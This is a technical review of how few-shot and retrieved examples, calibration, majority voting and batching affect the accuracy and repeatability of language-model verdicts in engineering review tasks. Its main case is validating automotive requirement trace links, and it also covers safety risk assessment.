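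The order of the examples can matter as much as their number. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which order alone changed accuracy by up to 30 points. Chung and colleagues found that as examples are added, order matters less for classification but more for mathematics with worked solutions. Order is still worth controlling with six examples and a yes-or-no question. If a program always prints the three valid pairs before the three invalid ones, the last label before the new case is always "No", and recency bias would pull every verdict toward "No". Tang and colleagues cite evidence that mixing the labels works better than grouping them. A program that alternates the labels could also vary which one comes last.

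### Balanced examples and real defect rates

Half of the example links in TVR's prompt are invalid, but only about a tenth of the project's links are. The prompt doesn't state this base rate, so a model that treats the examples as representative will greatly overestimate how many links are invalid.

*BiasICL* (2025) varied the share of positive examples given to models that read medical images, and the share of positive answers rose almost linearly with it. This tendency is weaker in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, according to a four-example test in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

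Ahmad and colleagues found that the mix of "yes" and "no" examples can also shift verdicts in one direction only. Their judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer, and they changed only its four examples. On one dataset, human reviewers accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 58% with one "yes" example, about 55% with two and 86% with three. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 7. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the judge accepted 83% and the reviewers 63.5%.

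The proposed explanation is that the judge already leaned towards yes, so "yes" examples pushed it further while "no" examples only cancelled the lean. Only one set of examples was heavy on "yes", and it also contained a different mix of question types, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction of the effect is what matters to a review team. In TVR's data, a plain top-k list would usually be full of valid links, and a model that reacted as this judge did would produce more misses. Balanced examples kept the judge's overall rate right but did little for its individual verdicts, which agreed only weakly with the human ones.

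TVR's own results show how differently models react to balance. Besides retrieval, Niu and colleagues tested a fixed prompt with 16 examples, eight valid and eight invalid. The shares in this table follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Model | Links rejected, no examples | Links rejected, 16 examples | Invalid links caught, no examples | Invalid links caught, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
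| Claude 2 | 0.3% | 67% | 2% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 1% | 54% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51% | 5% | 54% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 10% | 45% | 88% |

The same balanced examples made Claude 2 reject two-thirds of the links and Mistral 7B accept nearly all of them. A pull towards an even split would have left both near 50%. The rejection rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, moved to about the true share of invalid links. With retrieved examples, it rejected 200 of the 2,132 links (9.4%), and 190 of those were invalid. No push towards "no" appeared for that model on that task, but it may still affect borderline cases, where the text is ambiguous and the model's expectations have more influence.

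Including examples of both labels in the prompt can also stop a model from giving the same answer every time. In *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026), examples of both labels largely removed a tendency to answer "no" to everything. Two of the three models then reached about 85% accuracy, while the third, Llama 3.1 8B, answered "yes" too often.

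### Correcting a biased verdict

If a model gives a probability for each answer, a team can try to measure the bias and remove it. Contextual calibration, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, runs the same prompt with a neutral input such as "N/A" in place of the new case. Let $p_y$ be the probability of answer $y$ for the real case and $c_y$ its probability for the neutral one. The corrected probability is

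$$\tilde p_y=\frac{p_y/c_y}{\sum_{y'}p_{y'}/c_{y'}}$$

Suppose the neutral input gets 30% for "Yes" and 70% for "No", so the prompt alone favours "No". Correcting for this bias raises a real link from 40% for "Yes" to 61%, which changes the verdict from "No" to "Yes".

This assumes that a neutral input should get equal probabilities for "Yes" and "No", which is doubtful for a question about coverage. If both requirements read "N/A", they are identical, and a model could reasonably answer "Yes". With retrieval, the examples change with every case and so does the bias, so each verdict needs a second run with the neutral input.

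Batch calibration avoids the extra run by replacing $c_y$ with the average probability over many real cases. But it pulls the verdicts towards an even split. If a model rightly gives "Yes" an average probability of 90%, the correction lowers a link's probability of "Yes" from 80% to 31%, and the link becomes a false alarm.

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, tried both methods on models that decided whether short extracts from computer logs showed a fault. Half of the extracts were faulty, so the answers should have split evenly, but neither method consistently brought them closer to an even split. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) aims for a correction that needs only the examples and the model's own output, which would suit retrieval better.

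A team that knows its real defect rate can correct for it directly. Let $p$ be the model's probability that a link is defective, $e$ the share of defective examples in the prompt and $r$ the real share. If the model takes $e$ as the base rate, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r/(1-r)}{e/(1-e)}$$

If half the examples in the prompt show defective links but only 10% of real links are defective, correcting for the difference lowers a 70% probability of a defect to about 21%. With a 50% threshold, the model would then pass a link it had rejected.

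In a safety review 50% is usually the wrong threshold. If a miss costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the cheaper choice is to flag the link whenever

$$p'>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is just under 5%, and a link at 21% still goes to an engineer. Correcting for the base rate is also dangerous when a model doesn't need it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already rejected about the right share of links in TVR, so shrinking its probabilities would mostly have added misses.

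All of this requires probabilities, and some commercial services return only text. Reasoning models also usually reach their answer in their reasoning, before they write "Yes" or "No", so the probability of that final word is probably a poor measure of how close the decision was. With such models, a team can change the examples or the instruction but has no simple threshold to adjust.

### Whether recent models still need examples

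The newest tests have conflicting results, and none is about engineering requirements. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5 predict which of two research ideas would do better, with and without three fixed examples. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 four examples for various kinds of text classification. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 the yes-or-no question of whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. Patel and colleagues retrieved three labelled incidents for each log extract and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5.

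| Model and task | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning: research ideas (accuracy) | 61.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2: news topics (macro-F1) | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4: contract clauses (accuracy) | 92.9% | 53.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5: faults in logs (F1) | 0.566 | 0.695 |

GPT-5 barely changed at low or medium reasoning either. GPT-5.2 usually gained 1–3%, and nearly 4% at detecting sarcasm, where the right answer depends more on the annotators' judgement. The much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained over 10%. This fits the idea that examples help most when a model cannot work out the local standard by itself, as with "covers" in TVR.

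The contract result is the most worrying for a review team. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time with the examples and 45.5% without them, though "yes" was correct for only about half the clauses. The two prompts also differed in format, so the examples may not be the only cause. In a requirements review, a model that behaved like this would pass almost every defective link.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in the table given retrieved examples, and it improved the most. In a single run, its F1 rose on all four log collections, while its cost rose from $0.94 to $2.15 per thousand incidents. Some of the gain may come from near-duplicate incidents, a possibility Patel and colleagues did not rule out.

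Models from the second half of 2026 can still learn from examples when they have to answer without reasoning first. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra predicted positions in an artificial network with more than 80% accuracy when given 32 examples and with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, it might have needed fewer examples, or none.

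## How much accuracy improves in engineering tasks

The main experiment on TVR is the closest published test of questions like the lost-message one. Niu and colleagues had language models decide whether each of the automotive project's 2,132 links was valid. The requirements concern two kinds of fault, messages that never arrive and messages whose data cannot be right.

### Thirteen models and five prompts

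Niu and colleagues could use only the models that the company had access to through Amazon's Bedrock service. These 13 models were five Claude models from Anthropic, three models from Mistral, three Titan models from Amazon and two Llama models from Meta. All came out in 2023 or the first half of 2024, so even the newest is more than two years old.

The TVR study compared five prompts. The first had only the instruction, and the second also told the model to reason step by step. The third had 16 fixed examples, and the fourth was a variant of the third that involved running it ten times and taking the majority answer. The fifth was TVR's prompt, with six retrieved examples.

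Niu and colleagues tested all 13 models only on the two prompts without examples. The Llama and Titan models could not take a prompt long enough for 16 examples, which left eight models to test with examples. They used the best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for the majority vote and for retrieval, so the effect of retrieval is known only for that model.

The fixed examples were probably harder to beat than 16 drawn at random, because they covered every kind of case in the project. Stakeholder requirements in the project follow four wording patterns, each of which can either set or clear a fault code, and each link is either valid or invalid. The prompt had one randomly drawn example of each of the 16 resulting combinations.

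With the instruction alone, most models performed too poorly to be useful. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large rejected about 99% of the sound links. Claude 2 had the highest accuracy, 90.6%, but always answering "yes" would have scored 90.4%. The fixed examples raised macro-F1 for seven of the eight models given them, though only Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded 80%.

Niu and colleagues print percentages, so the table below gives recomputed counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

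| Prompt | Misses (of 204 invalid links) | False alarms (of 1,928 sound links) | Links an engineer must open | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (no model) | 204 | 0 | 0 | 90.4% |
| Instruction only | 113 | 323 | 414 | 79.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 19 | 486 | 671 | 76.3% |
| 16 fixed examples | 25 | 29 | 208 | 97.5% |
| Six retrieved examples | 14 | 10 | 200 | 98.9% |

(The majority vote over ten runs left accuracy almost where it was, at 97.6%.)

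The paper's percentages fit 204 invalid and 1,928 sound links, but its text gives 219 and 1,913. Niu and colleagues do not explain the difference. With retrieved examples, the model rejected only 200 links, so if 219 were invalid, it must have passed at least 19 of them instead of 14.

Total errors fell from 436 with the instruction alone to 54 with fixed examples and 24 with retrieved ones. Fixed examples brought most of the gain, and retrieval removed a little over half of the remaining errors. This is a good reason for a team that has nothing yet to start with fixed examples, which require 16 labelled cases and no database or embedding model.

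Whether retrieval is worth the extra work depends mostly on the misses, the dangerous errors, which fell from 25 to 14. Niu and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy between the two prompts was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). For the misses alone, a two-sided version of the same test gives a p of about 0.09. Retrieval clearly cut the false alarms, but the evidence that it cut the misses is weaker.

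The step-by-step prompt contained no examples, yet it missed only 19 invalid links, fewer than the prompt with 16 examples. Its accuracy suffered because it raised many false alarms. An engineer would have had to open 671 links, nearly a third of the project, to find 185 bad ones. Reasoning was therefore enough to find most of the defects, but the model also flagged differences that engineers consider unimportant. With current reasoning models, examples may mainly save engineers' time by reducing false alarms.

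The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. Niu and colleagues ran the step-by-step prompt from LiSSA, a general tool for finding trace links, on the same model. LiSSA's prompt is a general question about whether a link exists, while TVR's specifies the message or signal to check. With LiSSA's prompt, the model caught 98 of 219 invalid links, compared with 185 of 204 with TVR's, and raised slightly more false alarms.

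### The remaining errors and the forgotten links

With retrieved examples, the model still raised ten false alarms, mostly because it checked more than the message, and had 14 misses, mostly because it confused the trigger message with the one that mattered. Niu and colleagues suggest labelling the parts of each requirement before the model sees it, so that a trigger condition like "RUN" is marked as such. A program could also remove the trigger condition, since the engineers' rule ignores it. This would prevent most of the misses, provided the program always recognises the trigger correctly.

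They also suggest combining the model with a plain similarity score. The best similarity method in their comparison, Sentence-BERT with a threshold, made 292 errors, and they report that none of these overlapped with TVR's 24. If that is right, an engineer who checked only the 316 links where the two methods disagreed would have found every error either method made.

Niu and colleagues report that Sentence-BERT, the similarity method, accepted none of the 14 invalid links that TVR missed. This looks too good to rely on. Sentence-BERT accepted 80% of the invalid links overall, so one would expect it to have accepted most of those 14 as well, especially since those pairs shared a message name. The two sets of results also rest on different totals, 219 invalid links for Sentence-BERT and 204 for TVR. Combining the two methods takes little effort, but a team should first count how many errors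 they share on its own data.

TVR proposed 502 links that engineers might have forgotten to make. Two of the researchers checked them and found 429 (85.5%) correct. Nobody checked the other 1,417 candidate pairs, so the number of forgotten links that TVR missed is unknown.

Even so, engineers in this project had forgotten to make 429 links, about twice the number of invalid links they had made.

TVR's "yes" verdicts were much less reliable when it looked for new links than when it checked existing ones. When it checked existing links, 14 of its 1,932 "yes" verdicts were wrong (0.7%), compared with 73 of 502 (14.5%) when it looked for new ones. The difference came mostly from the mix of cases. TVR accepted 6.9% of the invalid links in the first task and perhaps 5% of the false pairs in the second (the exact figure depends on the pairs that nobody checked). But nine-tenths of the links in the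 first task were valid, while most of the pairs in the second were false, so wrongly accepted pairs made up a much larger share of the "yes" verdicts. An accuracy figure from one mix of cases can therefore be badly misleading when applied to another.

### Retrieved and fixed examples in other tasks

Two other studies used no examples, fixed or random examples, and retrieved examples on the same model, so one can put their results beside TVR's. Nanyonga and colleagues extracted hazards, events and consequences from 300 accounts of aviation accidents. Trad and Chehab had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, name the types of weakness in vulnerable code. The number of examples is in brackets:

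| Task and score | No examples | Fixed or random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automotive links, macro-F1 | 58.8% | 92.8% (16) | 96.7% (6) |
| Accident accounts, F1 | 3.7% | 31.5% (4) | 32.3% (4) |
| Code weaknesses, F1 | 36.4% | 65.7% (10) | 71.4% (10) |

In all three, more than four-fifths of the total gain came from having examples at all. But this doesn't always hold. In the study of vulnerability severity by Gao and colleagues, similar examples beat random ones by 15 points. Because most of the gain can come from having any examples, the comparison many papers highlight, between retrieval and zero-shot prompting, is very weak evidence about the effect of retrieval.

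The accident study used SmolLM2, which is tiny by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters. Given only instructions, it kept generating text until it reached the length limit in 71% of cases. A single example raised its F1 to 30.8%, probably in large part because the example showed what a finished answer looks like. Adding three more fixed examples raised F1 by less than a point.

Retrieval added another 0.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 2.40, so there may have been no real gain. But retrieval had few examples to choose from, because the pool contained just 12 annotated reports and every prompt used four of them.

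The content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their similarity. The retrieved examples included about twice as many environmental factors, such as wind or fog, as the fixed ones did, and F1 for environmental factors was 12.6% with retrieval and 0.5% without it. The retrieved examples included about half as many human factors, and F1 for those was 5.4% with retrieval and 16.0% without it. Nanyonga and colleagues did not deliberately vary the mix of factors, so they cannot say that it caused these differences.

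It would be a natural result, though, and it matters for how a review team selects cases. TVR's rule requires three invalid links in each prompt but doesn't require them to be invalid for different reasons. If all three fail because a message is missing from the list, the prompt contains no example of a link to the wrong type of fault.

Nanyonga and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 35 of the accounts. It did best with one example, reaching an F1 of 51.4%. So few accounts provide only weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the idea that a stronger model needs fewer examples to follow the format.

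Retrieval helped more clearly in Trad and Chehab's results. Similar examples beat random ones at every number of examples from one to ten, and F1 rose further, to 74.1%, with 20 similar examples. Trad and Chehab also tried copying the labels of the most similar piece of code, without using the model. This gave exactly the right set of weaknesses 41.8% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the model with ten random examples and 48.6% with ten similar ones.

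A program that only copies labels did better than the model with random examples and almost as well as the model with similar ones. Much of the benefit of retrieval here may have come from finding nearly identical code with the same label. Copying would work much less well for requirements, where changing one name can reverse the answer.

### Retrieval against fine-tuning

A team with many labelled cases has another option, which is fine-tuning. This means training a model further on the labelled cases so that its weights change, after which the prompt needs no examples. Trad and Chehab compared the two approaches on the same task:

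| Method | F1 | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 20 retrieved examples | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 83.3% | 69.3% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 84.8% |

Retrieval with only two examples beat the fine-tuned version of the same model. The fine-tuning took 48 minutes and cost $36.61. Trad and Chehab trained on 2,000 examples because Google's service limited the amount of data, and they kept its default settings. Tuning the settings might have made the fine-tuned model more accurate.

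But CodeBERT, a small, older model pretrained on a large amount of code, outperformed both versions of Gemini by a wide margin. Fine-tuning it took 40 minutes on one ordinary graphics card. Even DistilBERT, which was not pretrained specifically on code, did better than Gemini with retrieval.

Niu and colleagues did not compare TVR with a trained classifier. They argue that such classifiers perform poorly on wording they were not trained on, which is a reasonable worry in a project where the wording changes. But they had over 2,000 labelled links that followed four patterns, and small trained models handle such data well. Without the comparison, we don't know whether a trained classifier would have made as few errors as TVR, which made 24.

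The choice also depends on upkeep. If engineers change their minds about a case, a team with a database corrects one label and the next search uses it, whereas a team with a trained classifier has to retrain and retest it. A classifier like CodeBERT also gives a label without an explanation, while a language model can at least identify the message it could not find. Still, for a stable project with thousands of labels and a narrow question, leaving the small classifier out of the comparison would be hard to justify.

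### Learning the reviewers' conventions

In the compliance checks that Roman and colleagues studied, the examples had to show the analysts' convention for suppliers that meet a control through a cloud provider. The test used 45 company documents and 240 controls, and each answer could be "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence". GPT-4 performed best of the models tested.

Without examples, GPT-4 recognised at most 23% of the non-compliant controls when it worked from short passages. With examples, it recognised 55%. Roman and colleagues then also counted every "no evidence" answer as a failure, reasoning that a company that meets a control can usually document it. With both changes, recall for compliance failures was 85%, which is their headline result.

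Recomputing the counts separates the two changes. The percentages fit 183 controls, of which 75 were failures. If "no evidence" counts as a failure throughout, GPT-4 missed 23 to 25 of the 75 without examples and 11 with them. Its false alarms fell from 57 or 58 to 25, out of 108 sound controls. The examples therefore roughly halved both kinds of error. (The number of retrieved passages also differed slightly between the runs, but that is unlikely to explain so much.)

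A more serious problem with the comparison is that Roman and colleagues wrote the examples after studying the model's mistakes and used the whole dataset for testing. The examples therefore addressed the same errors on which the model was scored, and the improvement could be much smaller on a new supplier's documents. They also report that the firm's reviewers spent about 60% less effort after the system went into use, which suggests that it helped in practice, though saved effort is not evidence that the reviewers missed less.

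In a more recent study, *Evaluating Template- and Model-Guided LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Darif, Benlagote and El Boussaidi had GPT-5.4 rewrite 98 requirements from ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, to fit a fixed template. The model had to split any requirement that contained several actions, then choose the right sentence pattern and fill in its slots. Experts had rewritten the same 98 requirements as 146.

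This is a writing task with no verdict, but the examples worked as they do in TVR. For each requirement, a program retrieved the most similar ones from the rest of the dataset, together with the experts' versions. Darif and colleagues combined the scores for the three steps into one measure between 0 and 1:

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Error-handling requirements | Communication requirements |
|---|---|---|
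| Instruction only | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Passages from the standard (best setting) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Eight retrieved examples | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Retrieving passages from the standard barely helped, and adding them to the retrieved examples gave worse results than the examples alone. GPT-5.4 could already understand the requirements but could not write them the way the experts did.

On the communication requirements, the examples hardly changed the model's score for splitting the requirements (0.80 to 0.82), but they raised its score for filling in the slots from 0.44 to 0.78. The scoring was strict about wording, so a slot counted as wrong if the experts had written "detected error" and the model wrote "error". Some of the gain therefore comes from matching the experts' vocabulary, and a reader might have accepted many of the answers the model gave without examples.

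The gain on the error-handling requirements was much smaller, and the score fluctuated between 0.70 and 0.75 as the number of examples rose from two to ten. With only 53 requirements in that set, these differences may mean little. There were also fewer requirements to retrieve examples from, which could be why the examples helped less. Darif and colleagues did not test fixed examples, so it is unclear whether choosing similar examples made any difference.

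The small models tested also improved, but performed poorly with longer prompts. On the error-handling requirements, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 with no examples, 0.54 with two and 0.37 with ten.

### Questions that need judgement

The lost-message question is a matching task, so the examples only have to show which part of each requirement matters. Many review questions are harder. Judging whether an argument is convincing or how dangerous a situation is, for example, depends on knowledge that neither the item nor a label contains.

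In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, review assurance cases for a self-driving component, a lane-keeping system or similar vehicle function, an infusion pump and a messaging server. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough to use. Manufacturers submit these cases, which can run to hundreds of pages, to regulators.

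 They compared a plain instruction, step-by-step directions, and the same directions with one worked review of a different system.

One of the researchers rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average score across the four models improved from 3.2 with the plain instruction to 2.3 with the step-by-step directions. Adding the worked example left it at 2.3. Yu and colleagues recommend the prompt with the example, but the example made GPT-4o's score slightly worse, left GPT-4.1's unchanged and improved the other two by less than 0.1.

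This is weak evidence against examples, because the researchers tested only one, chosen at random and taken from another system. They also had no correct answers to compare the reviews with, so the scores reflect one person's opinion. Still, a clear list of steps produced nearly all of the improvement, much as the step-by-step prompt in TVR caught most of the invalid links without any examples.

In the infusion-pump argument, two different claims had the same label, G3. The claim that the pump prevents overdoses had no evidence below it, but the claim that it prevents underdoses did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the worked example in its prompt, wrongly reported both as unsupported. It had apparently confused the two claims, and an example from a past review of another system is unlikely to prevent that.

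The clearest warning about judgement comes from risk assessment in the car industry. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, engineers consider what would happen if a function failed in a particular situation. They rate how often the situation arises (exposure), how badly people could be hurt (severity) and how easily those involved could avoid the harm (controllability). The standard's table combines the three ratings into a risk class. The lowest, QM, requires only normal quality management, while classes A to D have increasingly strict safety requirements.

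Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such assessments from industrial projects for *SAFARI*. All concern one malfunction, unrequested drive force in a car, in situations that differ in speed, weather, road layout and who is nearby. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assessed 1,000 of these situations, so old models don't explain the results.

The models did have examples. For each situation, the program retrieved three from a pool of 1,600 assessed ones. Even so, the best macro-F1 for the risk class was 0.261, from GPT-5.5, which chose the right class 41.5% of the time. The situations in SAFARI fall into four classes, QM and A to C, and random guessing among four equally common classes would give a macro-F1 of 0.25. (The classes in SAFARI are far from equally common, so the comparison is only rough.)

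Controllability was the hardest of the three ratings. No model scored above 0.216 for it, while the best score for severity was 0.514. Rating controllability requires judging whether an ordinary driver could brake in time or a pedestrian could step aside. The model is given three similar situations with their ratings, but not the reasoning behind them. The situations that look most alike may also differ in the one detail that decides the rating, such as whether the pedestrian is in front of the car or beside it.

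The two engineers who reviewed each assessment agreed about 90% of the time before a senior colleague settled the rest, so human disagreement does not explain the low scores. People with the right training can apply the standard fairly consistently, but the models did not learn to do so from three examples. Wu and colleagues did not test the models without examples, so the examples may still have helped a great deal.

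Step-by-step reasoning had the opposite effect in SAFARI from the one in TVR. SAFARI's equivalent of a miss is a situation that engineers put in class A, B or C but the model puts in QM, so nobody would write safety requirements for it. Across the nine models, 14.9% of class A, B and C situations were missed with examples alone, and 41.0% when the prompt also asked for written reasoning. For class C, the most serious in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

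In TVR, more reasoning made the model stricter, because each extra detail it considered was another possible mismatch. In risk assessment, more reasoning may have given the models more chances to find reasons why the driver would cope. Wu and colleagues do not establish the cause. But a team can't assume that a prompt that reduces misses on one review question will do so on another, even with the same model.

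With examples alone, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 at naming the people at risk in each situation, as rated by a judging model that agreed closely with certified engineers. None scored above 0.20 at describing how the malfunction leads to the dangerous event. A review team could therefore split its questions between a model and the engineers. The model can check whether a risk assessment mentions the cyclist in the next lane, which is similar to checking whether message 1 is on the list, while the engineers would still judge whether the driver could have braked in time.

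## Whether the same case gets the same verdict

An accuracy score can stay the same while individual verdicts change. A model that gets 10 of 100 links wrong on Monday and a different 10 wrong on Friday is 90% accurate both times, but it has changed its answer on 20 links.

The flip rate measures this. If $v_i$ is the first verdict on case $i$ and $v_i'$ is the second, the flip rate over $n$ cases is

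$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[v_i\neq v_i']$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Between Monday and Friday it is 20%. With more than two runs, a team can average the rate over all pairs of runs. It should also work out the rate for defective items alone, since they are few and a change there can let a defect through.

A flip rate means little unless one knows what changed between the two runs:

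| What changes | What stays fixed | Verdicts to compare | Likely effect of retrieval on the flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole prompt and the model | Two runs of the same prompt | Lower, if the examples settle borderline cases |
| The examples | Case, instruction, model | Runs with two sets of examples | Lower, since there is no random draw |
| The wording of the case | Its meaning, instruction, database, model | Original and reworded case | Could go either way |
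| The database | Case, instruction, model | Before and after adding cases | Higher, since fixed examples never change |
| The model | The whole prompt, including examples | Old and new model | Probably lower |

Repeating an identical prompt shows how much verdicts vary by chance, which is the baseline for the other four tests. If 1% of verdicts change when the prompt and model stay the same, a 1% change after a database update is not evidence that the update had any effect.

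### Repeating an identical prompt

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score. The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same output. Niu and colleagues used temperature 0 for this reason and described the outputs as deterministic.

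A hosted model can still change its answer, because the server processes prompts from several users together in a batch. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result, and the size of the batch can change that order. The slight difference in scores is enough to swap "Yes" and "No" if they were almost tied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their prompt is in. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since it only controls the random choice of tokens.

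Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small open model, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were closest. When they ran each text alone twice, nothing changed.

A model that answers in one word has only one chance to diverge, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of differing, a 500-token answer would differ somewhere about 60% of the time. In a test on school-level maths problems, 53.8% of the written solutions differed in at least one token. A different word in the reasoning doesn't necessarily change the verdict, but current reasoning models may well be less repeatable than a model that answers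 in one word.

The effect also depended on prompt length. The batch made no difference at 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions. A team that tests by repeating a single prompt could therefore find no flips and wrongly conclude that its system is repeatable.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities in four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably with the batch, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. If retrieved examples raise the probability of "Yes" from 55% to 95%, the verdict should become more repeatable. Examples that contradict each other could make it less repeatable.

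Providers can make the calculation independent of the batch, but this slows the server down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a method from the company Thinking Machines Lab that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. The method cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%, and a later version cut it by about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request for repeatable output slowed a whole batch of 11 requests by 56%. Providers therefore have little reason to offer repeatable output by default. A team that runs its own model can choose it, or process one case at a time.

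### Taking a majority vote

One way to deal with verdicts that change between runs is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. When Niu and colleagues did this over ten runs with the 16 fixed examples, macro-F1 rose only from 92.75% to 92.92%. Recomputed counts show that false alarms fell from 29 to 20 but misses rose from 25 to 31, which is a worse result for safety review, where a miss matters more than a false alarm.

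At least 15 verdicts must have changed, six on invalid links and nine on sound ones. The 15 are only 0.7% of all links, but the six are 2.9% of the invalid ones. Niu and colleagues report using temperature 0 for all models. If they also used it for the vote, their results show that temperature 0 did not make the verdicts repeatable.

Majority voting can increase misses because it makes the model's more frequent answer even more likely to be the verdict. Suppose the model rejects a certain defective link in 40% of runs. A majority of 11 independent runs would reject it only about 25% of the time. If a team instead sent the link to an engineer whenever any of the 11 runs rejected it, they would catch the defect more than 99% of the time, but they would also get more false alarms on sound links.

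Voting also did little to improve safety in a medical test. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave eight models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They compared single answers with a majority vote, usually over 20 samples. They classed a wrong answer as a high-risk error if acting on it could plausibly harm a patient.

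| Information given to the models | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, single answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved reference text | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Expert evidence with one distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Better evidence helped far more than voting did. But the expert evidence was written to support the correct answer, so we can't expect a real system to improve as much.

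### Changing the examples

Alturayeif and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters, using GPT-4o mini on the NASA dataset CM1. They drew five random sets of each size (two, four and six examples) and ran every set five times at temperature 0.

Repeated runs with the same set of examples gave similar results, with standard deviations in F2 of 0.03 or less. Results varied more between sets, with F2 ranging from 0.49 to 0.61 and standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.08 across precision, recall and F2. Eight of the 15 sets did worse than the prompt with no examples, which scored 0.57.

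With four examples in the prompt, the model found 9 of the roughly 18 true links in the test data using one set of examples and about 12 using another. At least three verdicts therefore depended on which examples the program drew. The real number could be much higher, because the model may have found different links with each set. To measure how often verdicts flip, a team has to compare them case by case, with the examples in a comparable order, since order alone can change a verdict.

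A team that uses fixed examples draws them once, so its verdicts will be fairly repeatable, but it may have drawn a bad set. Retrieval removes the draw, because the same case and the same database give the same examples. On CM1, retrieving similar examples made the scores steadier than using random ones, though no better on average. The standard deviation in F2 was 0.02 to 0.03 with similar examples and 0.03 to 0.05 with random ones.

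Retrieval can also introduce an inconsistency that fixed examples avoid. Two links that differ only in a message name may have different nearest neighbours. The model could then apply "covers" more strictly to one link than to the other, even though each verdict is repeatable.

### Rewording the case

An engineer might change "does not receive message 1" to "message 1 is absent", which should not affect the verdict. With fixed examples, only the wording of the case changes in the prompt, but retrieval may also select different examples because the new wording changes the case's embedding. To separate the two effects, a team can run the reworded case once with the original examples and once with newly retrieved ones.

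The available evidence is about rewording the instruction, which is a different change but shows how sensitive models can be. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people and 15 language models to write instructions for judging whether a text was relevant to a search query, then tested the 24 usable instructions at temperature 0.

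On the yes-or-no version of the task, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges averaged a kappa of 0.43 with the model-written instructions and 0.27 with the human-written ones. The standard deviations were about 0.05 and 0.31, so some of the human-written instructions must have worked very badly. The people who wrote them were researchers experienced in using language models, and all had the same guidelines.

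In tests by Alturayeif and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B found only one of the 18 true links when the instruction asked whether a design element "directly" fulfils a requirement. It found seven when the instruction left out both this word and a mention of aerospace. With two random examples added, both instructions gave an F2 score of 0.45. Examples can therefore make the exact wording of the instruction matter less, at least for a small model that has misinterpreted it. TVR does not test whether examples also make the wording of the case matter less.

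### Adding cases to the database

When examples are retrieved, the prompt depends on what is in the database at the time. If a team adds cases, corrects a label or deletes an old project, some later prompts will contain different examples, which doesn't happen when the examples are fixed.

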